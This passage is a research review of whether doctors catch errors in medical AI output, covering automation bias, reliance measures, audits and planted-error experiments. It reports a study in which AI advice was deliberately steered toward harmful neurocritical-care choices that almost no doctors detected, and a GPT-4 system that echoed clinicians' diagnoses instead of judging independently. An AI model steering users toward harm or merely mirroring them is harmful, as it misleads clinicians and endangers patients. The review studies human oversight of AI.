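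Many of the false rejections were avoidable in principle. All the model's errors were among the 242 cases in which it was least confident, though the pathologists did not see its confidence. In the other 416 cases it was always right, and the pathologists still gave a different diagnosis more than 180 times.

When the model was wrong, the final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of the 120 readings. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong about the case without AI. Only the other 12 went from right to the model's wrong answer, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it.

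Researchers disagree about which cases to count when measuring reliance on AI advice. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the traditional method counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person was already wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves out cases in which the person and the system initially agreed, because they do not clearly show whether the person relied on the system.

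The pathology trial allows a rough estimate of how often pathologists deferred to the model. Of the 81 readings, 36 had only two possible answers, so the pathologist must have given the same wrong answer without AI. The other 45 asked for the organ where a cancer began, with five possible answers. In some of these, the pathologist may have first chosen a different wrong organ and then switched to the model's. The model therefore appears to have changed the diagnosis in between 12 and 57 of the 93 readings.

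When a pathologist makes the same mistake as the model, the pathologist may have deferred to the model or might have made the mistake anyway. The cause makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to the hospital because warning pathologists not to trust the model too much could prevent only the first kind of error.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To isolate the effect of advice, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that use only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which for a doctor come to

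$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the doctor changed to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the doctor kept her right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

A doctor who always copies the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Ideally, both would be 100%. In the pathology trial, relative AI reliance was 59% (473 out of 797) and relative self-reliance was 65% (22 out of 34). *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reported similar values, 64% and 65%, for doctors answering questions about skin disease.

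The relative self-reliance of 65% is much higher than the catch rate of 22% because the reliance measures leave out the 86 readings in which pathologist and model were both wrong. Even if the pathologists had kept all 34 of their right answers, they would have caught only 38 of the 120 errors, or 32%. Doctors can therefore score well on both reliance measures and still miss most of the model's errors, so a study needs to report the catch rate as well.

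These measures also require the doctor's opinion without AI, and both ways of getting it have drawbacks. Guo and colleagues took it from a separate session, so some differences may be ordinary day-to-day variation. In 20 readings, for example, a pathologist who had been right alone was wrong after seeing the model's correct answer, and that answer can hardly have caused the error. Other researchers ask for a first answer just before showing the AI's, but committing to an answer may change how a doctor responds to advice. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI helped clinicians more when they saw the case and the output together than when they had to judge the case first.

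The counts of caught errors are also small. Since all eight pathologists read every case, the 120 readings with a wrong prediction come from only 15 cases. A different set of 15 cases could have given a noticeably different catch rate.

### Errors that doctor and system share

The pathologists, working alone, were wrong in 72% of the readings that the model got wrong, but in only 15% of those it got right. Both were wrong in 1.6% of all readings, compared with the 0.4% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Shared errors limit what a doctor can catch, because she has no correct opinion of her own to compare with the output.

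Before a hospital starts using a system, it can check whether the system fails on the same cases as its clinicians. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit for LLMs in which clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without AI. The auditors then run a fixed version of the model on the same information, compare both with a reference standard chosen in advance, and sort the cases by whether the clinician, the model, both or neither was right. Two models can both be 90% accurate, but one may fail on the cases the clinicians get wrong while the other gets those cases right.

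The paper illustrates the audit with hypothetical results for 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. In the table, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), which is 2.1 times the rate expected from independence. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could refuse a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number, with a stricter limit for cases that could end in serious harm.

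That threshold may be too strict, because some cases are harder for everybody. Amoei and colleagues themselves cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Differences in difficulty alone can cause this. Suppose that half of a hospital's cases are easy and half are hard. The doctor is wrong in 4% of easy cases and 15% of hard ones, and the model in 3% and 12%. Their average error rates are again 9.5% and 7.5%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, both will be wrong in 0.96% of all cases, which is 1.35 times the product of their average error rates (0.71%) and fails the test.

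The audit also needs many cases. By the paper's calculation, a doctor and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer for 20,000 patients. An audit of 1,000 cases would include only about ten instances of a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases.

The four counts are useful even without a pass mark. In the hypothetical audit, the doctor alone is right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong (6.0 out of 7.5). In the pathology trial, the pathologists were right in only 28% of such cases. A doctor can't be expected to catch a larger share of the model's errors than she gets right alone, unless seeing the output helps her notice something new. She may well catch fewer, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians who are using the model.

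For LLMs, the largest comparison of errors is more encouraging. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases and more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from doctors, and asked five LLMs for their five most likely diagnoses in each case. Individual doctors listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, and in 30% to 38% of the cases where an LLM had left it out, depending on the LLM. The cases an LLM missed were thus harder than average for doctors too, but doctors could still have supplied the missing diagnosis about a third of the time. When a doctor and an LLM both put a wrong diagnosis first, they also chose the same one less often than two LLMs that were both wrong.

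Combining one doctor's list of diagnoses with one LLM's gave better results than either list alone. A statistical rule combined the lists by weighting each diagnosis according to its rank and its source's past accuracy, so no doctor read an LLM's answer and decided whether to believe it. The study therefore supports premise 2 of the safeguard argument, that doctors have something to add, but does not test premise 3, that they notice the errors. The LLMs also date from 2023 and 2024, and doctors may know the answer less often in the cases that newer models still get wrong.

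Doctor and system can also stop giving independent opinions once they exchange them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the clinician's. In the 58 cases they examined closely, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first, and 48% of the time when it answered after seeing the clinician's list. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a clinician who asks such a system for a second opinion may partly be getting her own opinion back, which she could easily mistake for confirmation.

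### Do doctor and AI together beat the better of the two?

A study can compare a doctor using AI with the doctor alone, with the AI alone, or with whichever of the two is better. The first comparison shows whether the AI helps the doctor. The argument that doctors are a safeguard depends on the second, which shows whether the doctor adds anything to the AI. The third shows whether the pair does better than either would alone.

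The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments and include fields outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The same researchers then built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and extracts their results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone.

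The averages combine two opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Both patterns appeared in one experiment with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People correctly identified 81% of birds alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If this holds for doctors, they will become less useful as a safeguard as models overtake them.

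These experiments may underestimate what practised users can do. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the evidence and found better results in studies where participants found out after each case whether they had been right. In most studies they didn't, so they had little chance to learn when the AI fails, and doctors in a clinic often don't find out whether they were right either.

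There is much less pooled evidence for medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without an LLM, and found ten. Only two could be combined for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is far too wide to show whether the LLM helped. Two other results gave a gain of about 5 percentage points on combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, but it is very uncertain what a new study would find. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians with the LLM did not always do better than the LLM. Pooling is also hard because studies measure different things. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies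 and found that they defined effectiveness inconsistently.

Individual trials mostly fit the broader pattern. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from clinicians using it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians' top three diagnoses for a kidney problem included the right one in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5's own top three included it in 77.1%.

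In 2009, Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" of informatics, which holds that a person with a computer does better than the same person without one. The trials support this theorem, although a comment in BMJ Digital Health & AI, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), argues that such results contradict it. The trials don't support the further belief that adding a doctor makes a good system better.

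The reason for the shortfall matters as much as its size. In the kidney trial, clinicians rarely abandoned a right answer because of the AI, so most of the 20-point gap probably comes from right suggestions that they did not accept. The pathology trial showed the same pattern. Of the 344 false rejections, 324 came from pathologists who had been wrong on their own and stayed wrong after seeing the right answer. Mistaken distrust caused many more wrong diagnoses than mistaken trust, partly because the models were far more accurate than the doctors and gave them few wrong answers to accept.

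## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

The model in the pathology trial was right so often that all the evidence about caught errors came from 15 cases. Researchers can get more cases by supplying the errors themselves. Such experiments test premises 3 and 4 of the safeguard argument directly, and their results vary widely. Junior clinicians in one experiment found about a sixth of the false statements in an LLM's answers, while intensive-care doctors in another stopped about four-fifths of the dangerous doses that an AI system seemed to recommend.

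### Automation bias, reasonable trust and shared errors

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that researchers later documented it in software that advises doctors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. A doctor may then make an error of commission, doing something wrong because the system recommended it, or an error of omission, failing to act because the system gave no warning, as with a falsely low sepsis score. Most experiments present a definite wrong answer, so they reveal more about errors of commission.

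A doctor who accepts a wrong output may have made the same mistake herself, as in the pathology trial, or she may have good reason to trust the system. Suppose that an AI system reports no fracture on an X-ray of a broken wrist. The doctor notices a faint line, is unsure what it is, and sends the patient home because she knows that the system is right about such lines 19 times in 20. Her trust is reasonable, even though the system is wrong this time. She would show automation bias if she only glanced at the image because the system had reported no fracture, and so missed a break that she would have seen with her usual care.

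Doctors who follow wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, or they may have had good reason to trust the system. Researchers need to measure how doctors do on the same cases without advice to rule out the first explanation, and to know what the doctors had good reason to believe about the system's accuracy to rule out the second. Few experiments provide both, so "automation bias" in their titles often means only that people did worse when the advice was wrong.

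### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast images that helps determine the next step in care. The supposed system suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and then a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

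| Radiologists' experience | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the 27 radiologists correctly read about 27% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion and 81% of those with a right one. When 12 suggestions in 40 are wrong, these rates give an overall error rate of about 35%. Copying every suggestion would have given an error rate of 30%. The five very experienced radiologists did slightly better than that, with an error rate of about 29%.

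The drop from 80% to 20% among the inexperienced readers reflects both the harm done by wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the readers would have done alone. If they would have been right 60% of the time, correct suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40. The radiologists also disagreed with the correct category about a fifth of the time, which suggests that some mammograms were open to more than one reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the experiment did not use a real AI system.

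It is also unclear whether automation had much to do with the effect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with written advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but it still misled them. The study used only eight cases, in an online tool, and its sample leaned towards less experienced doctors. Still, it suggests that inaccurate advice from a colleague might mislead a doctor just as easily as inaccurate advice from a machine. If so, warning doctors about machines would leave much of the problem unsolved.

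### A model with a deliberate bias

The errors planted in the mammogram experiment had no common cause, so the experiment did not test whether doctors notice bias. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this more directly in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant saw up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to get enough oxygen into the blood or carbon dioxide out of it. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

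Two cases came without AI predictions, as a baseline. Another six came with a model's predictions, and in three of these the researchers had made the model systematically biased. One biased version gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Help from AI | Accuracy, compared with 73.0% without AI |
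|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The experiment's baseline shows that clinicians did worse with biased predictions than with no AI. The harm from a biased prediction was about four times the benefit of a standard one. If these effects held in practice, and clinicians saw no explanations, the average benefit would disappear once a fifth of the predictions were biased. With the biased model, explanations improved results by only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

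In one respect, bias was easier to notice in the experiment than in a hospital. Participants could not have found a pattern in three biased predictions, but they only had to see that a prediction did not fit the patient, for instance that a woman of 84 had the swollen legs and enlarged heart of heart failure. An unfairly low score for a place in a care programme does not visibly conflict with the patient's condition in this way. Clinicians therefore had trouble even with bias that contradicted the evidence in front of them.

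A fair model can also lead to unequal results. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of skin disease to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. According to The Hospitalist, without AI help the dermatologists made the right diagnosis in 38% of cases and the primary care doctors in 19%. Both groups were less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from an AI system raised accuracy to roughly 51% among dermatologists and 32% among primary care doctors.

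Groh and colleagues used a system that was fair across skin tones, yet its help widened the gap in primary care doctors' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. The extra inequality must have come from how the doctors used the suggestions, so an audit of the system alone would have missed it. One conjecture is that the doctors had seen few diseases on dark skin and could not recognise a correct suggestion. This would fit the idea that a doctor needs some knowledge of her own to judge advice.

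### Wrong answers from language models

An LLM's answer comes with reasons and reads as though a competent colleague wrote it. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Several recent experiments show how doctors respond when the fluent text is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in NEJM AI in April 2026, reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of them were offered the model's original advice. For the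 other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult the advice.

Doctors offered correct advice in every case scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice in three of their six cases scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because the second group's other three cases came with correct advice. If the second group did as well on those three cases as the first group did, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. This figure doesn't measure how often doctors caught the errors, because a doctor who never opened the advice could also have been right.

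The trial shows that doctors trained in AI were still vulnerable to automation bias. It cannot show whether the training reduced that bias, because every participant had taken the course. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nevertheless interprets the trial as showing that the course made no difference. The trial also had no group without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or may only have missed the benefit of good advice.

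Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, did include a group that saw no explanations. Among 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking for help only when unsure would have missed many of the errors. Novices are an unfavourable test of the argument that doctors can catch AI mistakes, but hospitals do give AI tools to newly qualified doctors.

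The lowest catch rate comes from a study of junior clinicians published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026. Ashoo reports that the clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and that 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Ashoo notes that the study used simulated encounters and that its findings may not apply to experienced doctors. Missing a false statement also does not always harm the patient, since some false statements do not affect what the doctor does next. But if clinicians do not check more carefully when more is at stake, a hospital can't count on them to focus on the dangerous errors.

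*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a 2026 preprint by Hudes, reports an experiment that went further by making the AI's advice harmful on purpose. The researchers gave 225 doctors written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. When they steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, the doctors made a harmful decision in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was properly aligned. Because harmful choices were so rare with good advice, neither shared errors nor difficult cases can explain much of the difference.

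Only 2 of the 225 doctors detected the manipulation, but the doctors avoided the harmful choice about half the time, so many must have rejected bad advice without suspecting that someone had arranged it. Rejecting a bad recommendation protects one patient. A doctor who recognised that the system was steering its users would protect others too, because the hospital would then switch it off.

### Doctors who saw how their patients did

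Most of these experiments never tell doctors whether they were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas et al., 2026) tested whether doctors who could see the outcomes would soon learn to distrust a bad system, in two experiments about an invented disease with 223 doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one after another. An AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

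The classification did not predict how patients would respond to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. By the researchers' measure, which subtracts the recovery rate without the drug from the rate with it, the correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

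| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (right answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (right answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. At the stated recovery rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who counted recoveries in each group would therefore have concluded that the AI was right, although her own decisions had produced the difference. To discover the error, she would have had to compare the two groups either among only the patients she treated or among only those she did not.

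That comparison was also hard to make. A typical doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and in groups that small, chance alone would often produce a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points in recovery rates. So a doctor who gave the AI's label some weight after 60 patients was not obviously unreasonable. The paper's claim that the evidence contradicted the label is stronger for the doctors as a group than for any one of them.

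The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. Patients recovered just as often without it, yet on average the doctors rated it as moderately effective even for the "low sensitivity" group. The labels explain why the two ratings differ, but they may not explain why both were so high. People often believe that an ineffective treatment works when most patients get better anyway, and Vinas and colleagues had no group of doctors who saw patients without labels.

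In the first experiment, the doctors also rated the AI's reliability. Those who considered it unreliable followed its labels about as much as those who trusted it. A hospital that asks its staff whether they trust a system may therefore learn little about how much the system influences them.

Because of the design, the doctors lacked the advantage that premise 2 of the safeguard argument assumes they have. They knew only each patient's label, treatment and outcome, and they had no experience of the disease. The experiments therefore tested learning from results and did not test what a doctor can notice by examining a patient.

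### Doctors who stopped most of the dangerous advice

In a simulated intensive care unit, 38 intensive-care doctors each worked through six cases of sepsis. They had a mannequin to examine, a chart, a monitor and a member of the research team who played the nurse. In each case, the doctor first chose an hourly dose of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A supposed AI system then recommended its own doses, and the doctor could revise the decision. Finally, the doctor had to say whether to stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

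Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which a separate panel of specialists had checked. The doctors stopped about 82% of the unsafe recommendations, and stopped or questioned 92% if asking a senior colleague for an opinion also counts. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, and asked for a second opinion in 57% of those cases, compared with 40% before they had seen the advice. When the nurse tried up to three times to talk them out of their decision, 36 of the 38 doctors kept to it, but two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe dose.

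This is good evidence that doctors can recognise dangerous advice in their own field. However, they also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. By the break-even formula, and if both mistakes are equally bad, their intervention does more good than harm only when the share of unsafe recommendations is above

$$\frac{f}{d+f} = \frac{0.29}{0.82+0.29} \approx 0.26$$

where $d$ is the catch rate and $f$ the false rejection rate. In the simulation a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors passed this test. The next table shows what would happen with a better system if the doctors behaved in the same way.

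| Unsafe recommendations | Wrong decisions if nobody intervenes | Wrong decisions with the doctors | How many times worse an unsafe dose must be than a needless stop for the doctors to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 25% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 3 |
| 5% | 5% | 28% | 7 |
| 1% | 1% | 29% | 35 |

The last column matters most because the two mistakes are not equally bad. A large overdose of a drug that raises blood pressure can kill a patient. When a doctor needlessly stops a safe recommendation, she sets the dose herself, as doctors do now, and the patient loses only whatever advantage the AI's dose would have had. If one recommendation in 20 is unsafe, most people would probably still want doctors to check them, but at one in 100 the answer is less clear and depends on how much better the AI's usual doses are than the doctors' own.

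Some of the needless stops may not have been mistakes. Nobody knows the best dose of fluid for a particular patient with sepsis, and the doctors in the simulation prescribed very different doses from the same information. A doctor could regard a recommendation as safe for most patients and still prefer another dose for this one. The researchers had also told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system on patients during treatment. This fair warning may have made them more willing to stop any recommendation.

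Eye tracking showed that after an unsafe recommendation, the doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient, and they did not spend more time on the AI's explanation. They seem to have recognised that the dose was wrong without checking why. A specialist can reject an extreme dose on sight, but might need to look again to catch a subtler error.

### Why the results differ

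The results for the intensive-care doctors and for the junior clinicians in the hallucination experiment probably differed in large part because some errors were more obvious than others, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. A trial in the emergency department of a children's hospital allows a better comparison, because the same doctors checked the same documents for different kinds of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge papers made from a standard template or drafted by an LLM. The analysis included 117 cases, 58 of them with LLM drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing them.

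The doctors removed 18 of 22 additions that had no support in the record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An invented finding stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but when an abbreviation is expanded wrongly, she may read the words she expected to find there. The result is more relevant to practice than most because the model made the errors itself and the patients were real. None of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records was serious, so the trial does not show whether doctors would also have missed a dangerous expansion.

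Expertise also helps doctors resist wrong advice, though perhaps less than a hospital would hope. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave wrong answers in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a breast imaging simulation in which more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but only 20 trainees took part, and they read descriptions instead of images.

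In the simulated intensive care unit, junior doctors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, not significantly fewer than senior doctors did. They asked for a second opinion in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for senior doctors. A junior doctor who knows when to ask may be almost as good a safeguard as a senior one, provided that a senior colleague is available to answer, which may not be the case at night.

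The share of wrong advice in these experiments is far higher than any hospital should accept. It was 30% for the mammograms after the first ten, a third in intensive care, and half for the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice. The share can be high even when the errors are natural. In the trial described in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an AI system's own list of ten diagnoses left out the right one in 8 of 16 cases. Doctors may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in a hospital where errors are rare than they did in these experiments. None of the experiments varied the frequency of errors while keeping the errors themselves the same, so they can't show how large the difference would be.

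Planted errors also differ from natural ones in which cases they affect, because a researcher can plant a wrong answer in a case that most doctors would solve alone. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were right 73% of the time without AI, so their own judgment was usually correct when the biased model was wrong. In the pathology trial, where the model's errors were natural, pathologists working alone were right in only 28% of the readings that the model got wrong. Planted errors therefore tend to make doctors look like a better safeguard than they would be in practice. But they can make doctors look like a worse one if the researcher chooses the most tempting wrong answer, as in the neurocritical-care study, because a model's natural errors aren't chosen to be persuasive.

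The age of the models matters less here than it would in a comparison of accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models hallucinate less, but the doctors in Pakistan had to catch an error that the researchers had written. A newer model would not necessarily have made that error easier to recognise. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to test ways of making doctors more careful. The hallucination study is more dated, because its catch rate depends on the kinds of false statement that GPT-4o made.

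Finally, most of these doctors were reading about fictional patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on diagnosis with LLMs comes from fixed written cases, not from advice that arrives while a doctor is still asking questions. In a vignette study, a doctor cannot ask another question or notice that the patient looks worse, and her carelessness harms no patient. On the other hand, no one interrupts her, and she knows that someone is studying her decisions.

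Computers have interpreted heart tracings in ordinary care for decades, and they sometimes report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in patients who don't have it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which doctors accepted this wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which is close to the result in the simulated intensive care unit. Doctors are well placed to catch this error, since they have the same tracing as the computer and learned to read it in medical school. Even so, 10% of the cases ended in unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the heart rhythm and prevent blood clots.

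## What raises or lowers the share of errors caught

Doctors miss many wrong outputs, so developers have added explanations, citations, confidence scores and warnings to their systems. Hospitals can also change when a doctor sees the output, how much time she has, and whether a colleague checks her decision. Any of these measures could raise the share of errors caught simply by making doctors more suspicious of every output, so a test also has to count the correct outputs they reject.

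Suppose that a system is wrong in 10% of cases on a yes-or-no question, and that doctors reject 30% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. The formula for the final error rate then gives 16%. A blunt warning raises both rejection rates by 20 percentage points, which doubles the final error rate to 32%. A well-aimed warning raises only the catch rate, also from 30% to 50%, and the final error rate falls to 14%. Only the well-aimed warning improves discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. A simple measure of discrimination, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, stays at 20 points with the blunt warning and rises to 40 with the well-aimed one.

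### Heat maps and written reasons

An explanation should help a doctor if it gives her something to check. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. If a system reports pneumonia and the colour lies on a metal marker at the edge of the X-ray, she has good reason to doubt the report. But if the colour lies on the lung, she cannot tell from the map how the system used that area or whether its report was right. In Sarah Jabbour's experiment with a deliberately biased model, such maps made little difference.

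A written reason states what a finding is supposed to mean, so a doctor can compare it with the image, but it may reveal little about how the system reached its answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one model to classify photographs of skin and another, GPT-4V, to write reasons for the classification. When the first model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, GPT-4V supported the wrong answer by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other, which sounded like a standard sign of melanoma.

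Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. In one part, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how its advice changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
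| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have made people trust the AI more without helping them judge it. Greater trust helped on average because the AI was usually right. By these figures, written reasons would help more than the prediction alone as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 42% of cases.

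The other part of the study gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as resilience that comes with clinical experience. But accuracy could not fall much from 11.5%, and it would stay the same if a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

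A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise protects doctors from deferring to the AI when it is wrong, because more of the students were "deferential". However, the researchers counted people as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, and this could include people who would have missed those cases without the AI.

In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. The doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7 points when the AI gave written reasons and by 25.8 when it gave only a prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. Written reasons did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can better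 judge when to ask a colleague.

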